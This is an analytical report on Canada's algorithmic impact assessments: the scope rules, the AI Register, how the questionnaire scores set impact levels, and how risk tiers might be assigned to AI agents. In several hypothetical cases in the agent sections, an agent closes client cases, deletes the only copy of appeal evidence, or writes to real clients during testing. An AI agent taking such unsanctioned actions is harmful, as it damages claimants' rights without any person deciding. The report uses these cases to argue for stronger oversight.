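# Assigning Risk Tiers to AI Agents: Lessons from Government Algorithmic Impact Assessments

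## What impact assessments, risk tiers and AI agents are

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured review of how an automated system may affect people, which an organization completes before it uses the system. Canada made AIAs mandatory for its federal departments in 2019. The Canadian AIA is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards, according to *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official page from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The Secretariat supports the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for departments. The answers earn points, and the resulting score places the system on one of four levels. The higher the level, the more the department has to do before and while it uses the system.

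A benefits office might buy a tool that flags doubtful claims for an officer, who reviews each one and decides whether to pay. Later, the office might give the work to an AI agent that reads the claim, looks up the claimant's records and changes the payment itself. The two systems may use the same data and make the same mistakes. But an officer can catch a mistaken flag before it causes much more than a delay, whereas a mistake by the agent directly changes what the claimant is paid.

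Outside Canada, the term AIA is used more loosely. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, found people using it for a range of processes and documents, with no agreement on what counts as an impact or who decides. They described the Canadian form as "checklist-style". That is fair, though a checklist lets outsiders compare departments' answers because every department answers the same questions.

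### From environmental law to algorithms

Impact assessment is much older than the systems it now covers. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and to report the results in an environmental impact statement. Privacy impact assessment came later. Clarke (2009), in *Privacy impact assessment*, defined it as a systematic process for evaluating the potential effects of a project or proposed system on privacy, and found that its use had grown steadily from the mid-1990s. Clarke traced the idea to the environmental impact statement and to the "technology assessment" that an office of the US Congress practised between 1972 and 1995. Canada's Treasury Board introduced a policy on privacy impact assessments in 2002, according to an assistant privacy commissioner's testimony to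 a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca, 2008).

The best-known proposal to do the same for algorithms is *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, April 2018), published by the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. It proposed that public agencies assess their own automated systems for bias and other harms, and tell the public about each system before acquiring it. Agencies would then take public comments and let outside researchers examine the system for as long as it ran. People could formally challenge an assessment they thought inadequate or a system they thought unfair. Reisman and colleagues considered this right to challenge essential, because without oversight agencies could complete an assessment as a formality and then ignore it.

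Reisman and colleagues cited New Orleans as an example of what they hoped to prevent. The data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the city's police for free, so the system never went through ordinary procurement and the city council had less chance to notice it. After reporters revealed that the police were using it for predictive policing, the mayor's office let the contract lapse. Reisman and colleagues argued that an assessment before deployment would have brought out the objections earlier and might have led the city to reject the system. They also considered existing instruments inadequate. European data protection law requires impact assessments for some uses of personal data, but organizations don't have to publish them, and the law has no built-in review by outside researchers.

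Canadian officials were working on something similar before the AI Now report appeared. An early draft of the Government of Canada's white paper on responsible AI had a "risk test" as an appendix, which the drafters took out in November 2017 because they thought it belonged in a directive. Speaking later to a House of Commons committee, Alex Benay, then the government's chief information officer, compared the new tool to a privacy impact assessment. He called it "a prevention tool" that would show departments how much risk they were taking on, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

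The result was the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (the Directive). The minister responsible, Jane Philpott, launched it on 4 March 2019. The government's news release for the launch, *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2019), credits the text to open work with academics, companies and other governments. The Directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2021).

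Officials have revised the Directive several times since. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the rules to internal matters such as hiring and the security screening of employees. The amendments also required departments to publish the AIA before launching a system, and changed the Directive's scheduled review from every six months to every two years. The Secretariat completed a fourth review and published further changes in June 2025, according to its slides on the website of the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO).

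The Canadian scheme and the AI Now proposal overlap only partly. Departments assess themselves and publish the result, and for systems above the lowest level they must also obtain a peer review by outside experts before launch. But the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has no public comment period and gives outside researchers no standing access to a running system, so most outsiders have only the published form to go on. A claimant can use whatever recourse exists against the decision in her own case, but has no procedure for contesting the questionnaire behind it.

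### Who fills in the form, and when

The Directive applies to systems that make or support an administrative decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* summarizes this as any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Deciding whether to pay a benefit is one example. The guide's list of systems in scope includes tools that recommend approval or denial to an officer, even though the officer makes the final decision.

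The assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, a senior civil servant, or another person named by the head of the department is responsible for the AIA. It is therefore a self-assessment, in which the organization that wants to use the system also rates it. The Secretariat recommends that the work be done by a team with expertise in the service, its clients, the data and the design of the system. Practice has moved in that direction. In *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024), officials who oversee the AIA say that IT departments ran many of the early assessments, and that quality improves when lawyers and people who know the program take part. One of the officials, Benoit Deshaies, suggested that technical staff with no background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped to judge effects on people. Departments can ask his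 team for help but are not required to.

A department completes the questionnaire twice before launch. It does so first at the beginning of the design phase, to learn which safeguards and consultations to build in, and again shortly before the system goes live, to check that the answers still fit the system the developers built. In the benefits office, the first AIA might describe a tool that sorts claims by complexity. If the finished tool also estimates the chance of fraud, the second AIA has to reflect that.

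The department then publishes the final version in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data. Kaye found that William Tao, a lawyer who represents immigrants and refugees, used the published AIAs from Canada's immigration department as his main public source of information about its automated systems. Tao has criticized the AIA process, but when the immigration department attached an analysis of how one of its tools treated applicants of different genders and ages, he called the disclosure "unheard of".

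### Risk tiers and the four impact levels

A risk tier is a category of risk that determines which measures a system needs. Many organizations use tiers, and governments differ in how they set them. Canada calls its tiers impact levels. In the table below, the definitions in the middle column come from the Secretariat's AIA page. The right-hand column comes from the 2023 text of the Directive, which also describes how long a decision's effects tend to last at each level.

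| Impact level | Definition | Typical effects of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to no impact | Reversible and brief |
| II | Moderate impact | Likely reversible and short-term |
| III | High impact | Can be difficult to reverse, and ongoing |
| IV | Very high impact | Irreversible and perpetual |

"Impact" here covers effects on the rights, health and economic interests of people and communities, and on the survival of ecosystems. For example, wrongly flagging a benefit claim would first affect the claimant's economic interests, and could soon affect their health if they live on the benefit.

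Organizations sort systems into tiers because outside reviewers, lawyers and senior officials have limited time, and reviewing harmless systems leaves them less of it for dangerous ones. Benay told the committee that a chatbot that tells people whether a skating rink is open probably carries less risk than an automated border. Reisman and colleagues had made a related point about scope, writing that an agency should not have to assess the spell-checker when a public servant types up her notes in a word processor.

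There is also a legal reason for using tiers, at least in Canada. Procedural fairness is the duty of public bodies to decide cases by a fair process. As the Secretariat defines it in the Directive, this duty is stricter when a decision matters more to the person concerned. The levels apply the same principle to software. At Level I a system may decide without direct human involvement, while at the top two levels a human must make the final decision.

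Tiering saves effort, but it makes a wrong guess about a system's risk more harmful than it would be under uniform scrutiny, because the guess determines how much scrutiny the system gets. A system placed one tier too low escapes measures considered necessary for systems like it. Watkins and colleagues describe a more basic problem with any assessment, which is that its "impacts" are stand-ins for harms, chosen so that an institution can record and compare them, and can differ from what people actually experience. For example, a form might record an effect on a claimant's economic interests when the claimant has missed a rent payment. They add that an assessment does not repair anything by itself, since it only supplies information that someone still has to act on.

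### What makes an AI agent different

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as by sending messages, changing records or making payments, instead of only making recommendations. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026, says that generative AI may describe what should be done, "but agentic AI can attempt to do ...". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, issued the same month by the cyber security agencies of five countries, has a narrower definition. Under that definition, agents rely on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to plan and take actions on their own. The government guide's glossary does not mention language models. This difference hardly matters for the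 benefits office, because the claimant is concerned with whether the system can change the payment.

AI systems differ in autonomy, meaning how much they do without a person directing or approving it. A Government of Canada guide illustrates four levels of autonomy with the example of scheduling a meeting. At Level 1, the software suggests free times and a person sends the invitation. At Level 2, it drafts the invitation for a person to approve. At Level 3, it books the meeting on a general instruction and notifies the user. At Level 4, it monitors the participants' calendars and can rebook within set limits, passing exceptions to a person. These levels are easy to confuse with the impact levels, but they measure only autonomy. A tool that only suggests which refugee claims to refuse has almost no autonomy but could help to ruin someone's life, while a fully autonomous meeting scheduler could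 do very little damage.

The line between recommending and acting is also less firm than it looks. The guide warns that employees under work pressure may come to treat a system's recommendations as decisions. If the benefits officer approves every flag without opening the file, the tool is in effect deciding claims, even though its design has not changed.

The Directive has always covered decisions made without an officer, as well as partly automated ones. A conventional program that recalculates a payment by formula and issues it would also need an AIA if the formula replaces someone's judgment. An agent differs in that it chooses its own steps, some of which may have effects that nobody listed in advance. In a hypothetical case from the guide, a department sets up an agent to draft replies to clients and pass their cases to the right team, but certain replies automatically mark a case as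 closed in the ticketing system. During a busy period, the agent starts triggering closures, and some clients get incomplete service. No official decided to close those cases, and an assessor who asked only what decision the system supports could easily have missed the possibility.

This matters for tiering because the Canadian level descriptions all start from "the decision". With the flagging tool, an assessor can name the decision, judge how bad a wrong decision would be and choose a level. The payment agent makes the same decision, but it may also edit an address, write to the claimant or open a file it did not need, and each of these actions can go wrong separately.

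Anyone who assigns a risk tier to an AI agent, or reviews one, needs to know how organizations arrive at their levels, whether those levels are right, and whether a scheme designed for decisions still works for systems that act. Canada has several years of published assessments that provide evidence on the first two questions. The third is newer, and the Canadian government's 2026 guide leaves it open, because departments considering an agent must still consult on whether the Directive applies.

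## Deciding which systems must be assessed

Before anyone scores a system, someone has to decide whether it needs an AIA. In Canada, the department that wants to use the system decides, with help from its lawyers if it is unsure. In its scope guide, the Government of Canada does not ask departments to publish a finding that a system is out of scope. Outsiders therefore see the levels of the systems that reached the questionnaire but learn nothing about those a department ruled out.

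### The Canadian scope rules

According to the guide, the Directive applies only to a system that meets five conditions. First, a federal department must use the system. About 97 institutions count as departments. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, does not, because the law that created it excludes it. The Directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces.

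The department must also have developed or bought the system after 1 April 2020, when the first year's grace period ended, or have significantly modified an older system. Significant modifications include using the system on a new group of clients and giving it to another department for a different service. Routine maintenance and security patches do not count.

The third condition is that the system makes or supports an administrative decision. These decisions include granting a permit, admitting someone to Canada, and launching an investigation into a person's conduct, even if the investigation finds nothing. A system supports a decision if it gives an officer a score or summary, or makes one of the smaller decisions that lead to the final one.

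The system must also replace or assist human judgment. A tool that sorts applications by complexity, using machine-generated criteria, is in scope, but one that sorts them by age and province, following rules in legislation, is not. In the benefits office, the fraud-flagging tool would meet this condition, but a program that multiplies a published weekly rate by a number of weeks would not. The type of technology does not matter, so a set of rules written by hand can be in scope, while a chatbot that directs people to government websites is not.

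Finally, the system must be in production, meaning that it affects real clients. A small pilot counts if its outputs contribute to decisions about some clients, but a trial on sample data does not.

A separate exclusion covers national security systems. The government still asks departments to follow as much of the Directive as they can without harming security, and it considers publishing an AIA possible in some cases. Kaye mentions that Transport Canada published an assessment for a security program that checks air cargo for explosives and other threats before the cargo leaves for Canada.

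When the 2023 amendments extended the Directive to internal services, the Government of Canada gave departments until 25 April 2024 to make existing systems comply. Some assessments of internal systems appeared around that time. Government of Canada records show that the Secretariat published one in February 2024 for a staffing pilot called Knockri, and that the department that handles federal pay published another in April for an AI assistant meant to clear a backlog of pay cases.

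### Published assessments and the AI Register

Departments have published few AIAs. Western News (2024), the news service of Western University in Ontario, reported 18 in April 2024. Kaye counted 22 that August, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

Canada's Open Government Portal has at least six newer assessments. In late 2024, the border agency published one for its remote reporting program, and the federal police published one for a transcription and translation tool. The employment department added three in 2025, on student loan repayment, inspections of employers and the foreign worker program. That August, the immigration department released one on facial recognition for passports. These bring the total to at least 28, unless a department has withdrawn an assessment.

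The federal AI Register contains many more systems, with 409 entries. The government launched it on 28 November 2025 with entries from 42 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, calls it "a pretty rough set of data" meant to start a discussion. Officials assembled it from existing material, including AIAs, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests, according to the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page in the OECD's database of AI policies.

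In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries. They counted systems by intended user, department, developer and status, then coded the descriptions with a framework that covers the software, the bureaucratic process around it and the discretion of the people who use it. One author did the first round of coding and the group settled disagreements by discussion. They did not measure how often independent coders would agree, so their interpretations of the wording are less firm than their counts.

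Government employees are the intended users of 86.3% of the systems. The entries describe what the tools do and how much time they might save, but rarely how staff learn to interpret the outputs or what happens when a tool is wrong. Almost a quarter of the entries do not specify the system's data practices. The border agency uses a tool called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review a flag, so a reader can't tell whether a flag is a suggestion or leads automatically to a check.

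They conclude that the register makes systems visible but doesn't help people contest them. Their evidence comes from the entries, which may leave out a department's good training and review procedures. The AIA includes questions about audit trails, recourse and data quality, so a published assessment would fill some of these gaps.

### Why the two counts differ

The register and the Directive cover different things, so comparing 28 assessments with 409 systems does not show that departments have ignored the Directive for more than 90% of their AI.

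Das and colleagues count 44% of the registered systems, or about 180, as still in development. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to publish the final AIA before production, so most of these systems' AIAs would not be due yet. Another 39%, about 160 systems, are in production. Some of those may predate the Directive, since the government's AI systems go back as far as 1994. Others belong to institutions the Directive does not cover, such as the Canada Revenue Agency, which has an entry for a tool that looks for fraudulent transactions. The register also includes the translation service DeepL Pro and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which do not support administrative decisions in ordinary use.

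AIAs and register entries can also differ in what they count as one system. The immigration department's single AIA on privately sponsored refugees covers several "automation tools", any of which could have its own entry in a register. The Directive also applies to software that is not AI, so a department may have to assess a system that would never appear in the AI Register.

The 86% of systems built for employees may still need assessment, because that figure describes who operates a tool, and the person affected may be someone else. For example, the employment department has a system that highlights essential details for officers who review applications to hire foreign workers. Only public servants use it, but it supports decisions about employers and, indirectly, about the workers they want to bring to Canada. Fuzzy Search is also an internal tool, and the scope guide lists fuzzy matching,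 which finds records that nearly match, as an example of an activity in scope. Only the tool's age or a national security role might exempt it.

None of this shows that departments are complying. Das and colleagues noted that the entries contain few completed AIAs, and they cite a separate register from Western University in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had public government assessments. Like the comparison with the federal register, that percentage is a weak measure of compliance unless someone first removes the tools that never needed an AIA.

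To measure compliance, a researcher would have to apply the scope conditions to each of the roughly 160 systems in production. The register makes this difficult because none of the fields that Das and colleagues list records whether a system supports an administrative decision. According to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, officials were drafting a second version of the register in June, and it is due by the end of 2026. The new version is meant to include information on training data, bias and privacy measures. A field stating whether the Directive applies and, if not, which condition the system fails to meet would be a simpler addition and would help more with checking compliance.

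### Chinook and the meaning of "not AI"

The immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to process visa applications faster. It condenses complex files into simplified views for officers. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) recounts that immigration lawyers and advocates worried that officers were relying on these views instead of reading full applications, and pointed to refusals with generic reasons that seemed unrelated to the applicants' evidence. The department maintains that Chinook is a Microsoft Excel-based tool, not an AI system, and that it does not make decisions itself.

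This answer matters because the register lists only AI. Das and colleagues found no system named Chinook in the register and could not tell whether the department had left it out or described it under another name.

The Directive covers software that is not AI, as well as software that leaves the final decision to an officer. The guide's examples of systems in scope include one that summarizes client information for an officer to use in determining eligibility.

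The department has a stronger argument that it introduced Chinook before the April 2020 start date, so the Directive would apply only if the department has significantly modified the tool since then. It could also argue that Chinook rearranges a file without assisting anyone's judgment, but that is harder to defend because any summary involves a choice about what the officer sees.

The same department has published an AIA for another system, which sorts temporary resident visa applications by risk. An applicant can read a detailed assessment of the software that sorted her file, but the register contains nothing under the name of the software that may have summarized it for the officer. The sorting system may well deserve closer attention, but that should depend on its effect on applicants, and knowing whether a tool runs in Excel is almost no help in judging that effect.

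### Agents that make no administrative decision

The definition of an administrative decision causes a similar problem with agents. Suppose a department gives an agent the job of freeing up storage, and it deletes the only copy of the evidence for a claimant's appeal. She could lose her benefit, just as if an officer had refused it. Yet the Directive would not appear to apply, because freeing up storage does not seem to affect anyone's rights and nobody made a decision about her.

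Purchasing is less clear. An agent that buys more storage from an existing supplier probably doesn't make an administrative decision. An agent that chooses between competing bidders might make one, because businesses also count as clients and the choice affects their interests.

The production condition also has a gap. It exempts experiments on the assumption that a system can't affect clients if nobody uses its results in decisions about them. That assumption is reasonable for a model that produces scores in a test environment, but a test agent with a working email account can write to a real client before anyone has looked at its results.

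The Canadian government encourages departments to consider following the Directive voluntarily for AI systems outside its scope. An organization that borrows the Canadian method for agents would do better to add a second trigger based on permissions. Any system that can delete or change records, spend money or contact people outside the organization would then need an assessment, whether or not it supports an administrative decision. This would include many harmless systems, such as most meeting schedulers, so the first stage of the assessment would have to be short. Someone outside the team that wants the agent should also confirm any finding that it is exempt. Otherwise the team could exempt its own agent, which is also the objection to the EU rule that lets a provider declare its own system exempt from the high-risk requirements.

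To decide whether a product needs this assessment, an assessor should ask for its list of permissions and ignore its name. The Canadian government has a tool called the "AI Agent for Travel", which the OECD describes as giving public servants quick answers about travel rules and expense claims. Nothing in that description suggests that it books flights or files claims, so it seems to be a question-answering assistant despite its name. Mistaking an agent for a simple assistant is more dangerous. The AI Register leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products and gives virtual assistants as an example, but a supplier could later add the ability to send messages or change files.

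Canadian officials are still working out how to keep track of AI agents. From July to September 2026, the federal government sought views on better ways to follow agents' activity and interactions, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026).

### What counts as one system

Once an agent is in scope, the assessor must decide what counts as part of it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat assigns an impact level to an "automation project", which works well enough for a tool with one purpose. For an agent, there are at least four possible units to assess.

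| Unit of assessment | In the benefits office | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model behind the agent | One set of tests can serve many uses | Ignores what the agent can do, and to whom |
| Agent with its permissions | The model plus its access to claims, records and payments | Covers every action technically open to the agent | Ignores who is affected and who supervises |
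| Deployment | That agent in one benefit program, with its clients and staff | Connects the actions to the people they affect | Can miss errors that pass between systems |
| Whole workflow | Everything from the arrival of a claim to the payment | Covers those errors and the staff's part in them | Hard to delimit and to keep up to date |

Assessing the model saves the most work. Microsoft accounts for 46 of the systems in the AI Register, and it would be wasteful for every department to repeat the same tests on the same product. But the same model can draft a memo in one office and stop someone's benefit in another, so a model assessment is useful as evidence for a later assessment but can't replace it.

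An assessor can learn much more about an agent's risk from its permissions than from its model. If a benefits agent that could only give bad advice is given access to the payment system, it could stop a person's income, even though its model hasn't changed. Still, two agents with identical permissions can carry different risks if one handles small travel refunds and the other disability benefits.

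Assessing each deployment also fits the existing Canadian rules best. Under the scope guide, a department that takes over another department's system for a different service must treat it as new. Such reuse is already common with chatbots. Several departments have adopted or adapted CANChat, which the federal broadcasting and telecommunications regulator built. If they later enabled their versions to act, each version could affect different clients and records.

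The deployment seems the best default unit of assessment, with the full list of permissions attached. Where agents pass work to each other without a person checking it in between, the assessor should extend the unit to the whole workflow. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for registering AI agents as legal objects, defines an agent broadly enough to include a system of several agents acting together and any agent that another agent creates. Under that kind of definition, the assessment also has to state whether the system can add new agents.

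Assessing a narrower unit would make it easy to divide a risky process into parts that look harmless. One agent might summarize a claim, a second recommend an amount and a third issue the payment. If each agent were assessed separately, each task could seem modest, and no assessment would cover the risk that a claimant is paid too little because the first agent left her child out of the summary.

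## Calculating a risk level from a questionnaire

Once a department has decided what to assess, the Canadian tool adds up the points for the risk questions to get a raw impact score of up to 169. The questions about safeguards produce a mitigation score of up to 77. If the mitigation score is high enough, the tool takes 15% off the raw impact score. The result is the current score, which determines the impact level.

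The current figures in the table come from the AIA page that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat updated on 28 May 2026. The older figures come from the Secretariat's description of the previous version.

| Area | Questions now | Maximum now | Questions before | Maximum before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 16 | 27 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
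| Impact | 20 | 52 | 20 | 42 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 10 | 44 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **51** | **126** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Safeguards for data quality, fairness and privacy | 37 | 67 | 32 | 44 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **34** | **46** |

Each scored answer is worth a fixed number of points, which anyone can look up because the tool's code is public. The documentation in the Government of Canada's code repository, *aia-eia-js*, gives an example question where "Yes" scores 3 points and "No" scores 0.

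### From points to a level

The Secretariat defines the levels as percentages of the maximum. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%. Published results give the score in points, so a reader who wants to know how close a system came to the next level has to do the division. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance system, for instance, list a current score of 30 and an impact level of 1. The reader also needs to know which version the department used. A score of 65 was 52% of the previous maximum, which meant Level III, but it is only 38% of the current one, which means Level II. (The same system would probably collect more points today, since there are more questions.)

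Suppose the benefits office's fraud-flagging tool has a raw impact score of 90. That is 53% of 169, so the tool is at Level III. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, meaning 62 or more of the 77 points, the deduction lowers the impact score by 13.5 to 76.5. That is 45% of 169, so the tool is then at Level II.

The deduction can lower a system by one level at most. Whether it does depends on where the raw score lies within its band.

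| Level before the deduction | Raw scores at that level | Raw scores that fall one level |
|---|---|---|
| II | 44–84 | 44–49 |
| III | 87–126 | 87–99 |
| IV | 129–169 | 129–149 |

Because the deduction is a percentage, it removes more points from a higher score. Good safeguards can therefore lower the level for a larger share of high scores than of low ones. About half of the possible Level IV scores can fall to Level III, but only about one in seven of the possible Level II scores can fall to Level I.

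The threshold is also abrupt. A department with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction, while one with 62 gets all of it, whichever safeguards earned the points. Consultations are worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could score nothing for consulting people and still qualify. The benefits office might qualify largely through good audit trails and privacy measures, which would help it investigate a wrongly stopped payment but might do little to prevent one. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), a legal study of how to assess AI's effects on rights, objects that the Canadian government gives no evidence for either the 80% threshold or the 15% deduction.

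### Can safeguards change the level?

The Secretariat says that departments should take the measures required at their level, but that "their implementation does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". Only a new AIA can change the level. This seems to contradict the deduction, which is meant to credit safeguards.

The two rules are compatible if read narrowly. Installing an audit trail does not change the risk level by itself, but it may earn points the next time the department completes the questionnaire. The benefits office could therefore receive Level III in its first assessment, add safeguards, and receive Level II in its second. The Directive would then no longer require an officer to make the final decision.

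The office might not have to wait for the second assessment. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has a separate version of many safeguard questions for projects still in design. These versions ask what the department will do, so a plan can count before anyone has carried it out. Some of the questions also concern things the Directive requires of every system, such as a way for clients to challenge a decision, so a department can earn some of the points it needs for the deduction just by complying.

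One reasonable argument for the deduction is that it gives project teams a reason to think about safeguards early, when changes are easier to make. The 15% cap also prevents them from using it to lower a Level IV system to Level I. But the level is supposed to determine which safeguards a system needs, so it makes little sense for safeguards to lower that requirement. The stakes for a claimant whose benefit stops are the same however well the office documents its data. Anyone judging a published assessment should also work out the level from the raw impact score and, if the two levels differ, look most closely at the safeguards that earned the deduction.

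### One grave answer among many

Since the raw impact score is a sum, low scores on some questions can offset a very high score on another. For example, a system that gets the maximum in both the decision and impact areas would have irreversible, permanent effects and a very high impact on people's rights, health and income. Those areas would give it 60 points, or 36% of the maximum total, which is Level II. It would need another 27 points from the project, system, algorithm and data areas to reach Level III.

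Most systems that make such decisions would probably score those 27 points, since the four areas offer 109 in total. But the level would then depend on matters such as where the data came from, even though the consequences alone should be enough to determine it.

Mantelero considers adding points this way incompatible with how lawyers treat fundamental rights. He argues that an assessor should rate the effect on each right separately, because a credit scoring system that discriminates does not become acceptable by protecting personal data well. By his count, effects on fundamental rights could contribute at most 20 of the 126 points in the previous version, even on a generous reading.

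His objection is strongest against a score used to decide whether a system is acceptable. The Canadian score is used to set how much scrutiny and supervision a system gets. A sum is easier to defend for that purpose, because a project with a dozen moderate problems may need as much review as a project with one serious problem. But the two projects can get the same score even though they need different kinds of review. A project with a dozen data problems needs a data specialist, while a project with one irreversible decision mainly needs someone with the authority to stop that decision.

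### Why data outweighs the decision

The data area is worth 55 points and the decision area 8. This gap is less of a problem than it looks, because the decision area measures only how many fields a decision touches, not how serious the decision is. In its single scored question, a department ticks the fields that the decision concerns. The 2025 wording lists eight, including health services, social assistance, immigration and licensing, which suggests one point for each. Refusing a refugee claim might therefore score one point in this area.

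The impact area, worth 52 points, covers the seriousness of the decision, so it is fairer to compare the 55 points for data with the 60 for the decision and its effects together. Mantelero also acknowledges that some questions in the data and project areas concern rights, such as those about data protection or the vulnerability of clients.

That still gives data a lot of weight. The questions cover personal information, security classification and possible bias, but also whether the system takes input from sensors, connects to other IT systems or analyses images. Many of these features make errors or leaks more likely. They probably serve as a rough substitute for the likelihood of harm, since the 2025 wording has no question about how often the system is wrong. In some cases they are a poor substitute. If two tools wrongly stop benefits equally often, the one that runs on a single in-house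 database will tend to score lower, although its claimants are no better off.

A related problem is that most of the impact questions ask about the effects of "the decision", whether or not it is correct. Mantelero gives the example of automated decisions on access to free health care. Every such decision affects the right to health, but an assessor needs to know what happens when a flaw in the system leads it to refuse someone unfairly. The 2025 wording comes much closer to this with a question about the impact on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. For a fraud-flagging tool, the answer to that question may be the most informative one on the form.

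Enlarging the questionnaire barely changed the balance between the data and impact areas. Data fell from 35% of the maximum score to 33%, and impact from 33% to 31%. Most of the added weight went to the system and algorithm areas, which together rose from 6 points to 32.

### What happens when nobody knows the answer

The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the safeguard questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. For the risk questions, however, the rule can understate the risk, because an unknown answer adds no more points than the safest answer.

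Suppose the benefits office buys its tool from a supplier and has a raw impact score of 87, the lowest whole number in the Level III band. One of its answers, based on information from the supplier, is a "Yes" worth 3 points. If the office had never asked the supplier, it would have had to choose the option worth 0 points, and its score would be 84, which is Level II. An office that investigates a risk and finds it can therefore end up with stricter requirements than one that doesn't investigate.

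The rule may exist because a department can't know everything at its first assessment and can fill in the gaps at the second. But the Secretariat does not limit the rule to the first assessment.

Under the 2025 wording, a department can answer "Unsure" when asked whether the training data represents the clients and whether it contains biases, but it then has to explain why. This lets readers see what the department did not know, but it removes the advantage of not knowing only if "Unsure" earns as many points as the worst answer. An organization that borrows the questionnaire should give every unknown risk the same score as the worst answer, and let the team lower that score when it has evidence.

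### Scores between the bands

The official bands leave gaps, since Level II ends at 50% and Level III begins at 51%. Raw impact scores of 85 (50.3% of the maximum) and 86 (50.9%) fall between these two bands, and 43, 127 and 128 fall in similar gaps. Rounding to the nearest whole percentage would put 85 in Level II and 86 in Level III, but both would be Level III if that level starts as soon as a score passes 50%. The deduction can also produce such scores, such as when it reduces a raw impact score of 100 to exactly 85.

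Few systems will score in these gaps, and the online tool assigns a level automatically. The gaps mainly affect people who check a score by hand or copy the method. Those people can avoid the problem by defining each band in points.

Because the bands are equally wide, Level IV is harder to reach than it looks. Each level covers a quarter of the scale, so Level IV starts at about 129 points, or 76% of the 169-point maximum. Hardly any system could come near that maximum, if only because its decisions would have to concern health, immigration, licensing and every other field on the list at once.

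### How officials chose the weights

Scoring was difficult from the start. In 2018, Corriveau, a government lawyer working on AI policy at the Secretariat, called it "our greatest challenge" in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. He reported that his team had developed two scoring systems and considered neither optimal, and he asked to present the problem at a machine learning conference so that researchers could help.

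The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* preserves an early version of the tool, which had around 57 questions and took 35 minutes. It gave separate percentages for the impact on people and businesses, the impact on government institutions, data management, procedural fairness and complexity, along with a final result. A reader could quickly see, for example, that a system had well-managed data but a severe impact on individuals. The current design gives more prominence to a single total, although the individual answers still show some of this detail.

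The best account of the weights comes from Kaye's March 2024 interviews with Benoit Deshaies and his colleague Dawn Hall for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. According to Kaye, the Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others, and has adjusted the scoring as it added new questions. The use of personal data, for example, adds points. Kaye does not report any statistical method or any comparison with harm that systems have caused. The weights therefore seem to be the considered judgement of the officials who run the scheme. That is a legitimate way to set them, but it makes a score of 53% a judgement about risk rather than an objective measurement.

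Mantelero found some of the results hard to justify. In the version he examined, serving particularly vulnerable clients added 3 points, while creating or worsening barriers for people with disabilities added 4. He thought this gave disability too much weight compared with other vulnerabilities. The comparison is not quite fair, because a system can serve vulnerable people without making anything harder for them. But he is right that officials have not explained the difference, and nobody can tell from the code whether they intended it.

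The questionnaire grew in stages. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat describes an earlier version with 48 risk questions and 33 on safeguards, compared with 51 and 34 in the version shown in the table. Some additions addressed specific gaps. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff consultation report by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, found that the Directive did not properly consider whether departments had good reasons to automate, and recommended adding questions about those reasons. Other additions covered personal information and how a system affects people of different genders and ages.

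Officials also removed some questions and moved others. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024), an earlier draft of the new wording, still included a question about whether the stakes of the decisions were "very high". Mantelero had criticized that question as too open to interpretation, and it is absent from the 2025 text. The question of whether anyone in the department is accountable for the system was among the safeguards in the 2024 draft, but is among the risk questions in the 2025 text. This move affects scoring because risk points always count towards the current score, while safeguard points count only if their total reaches the threshold.

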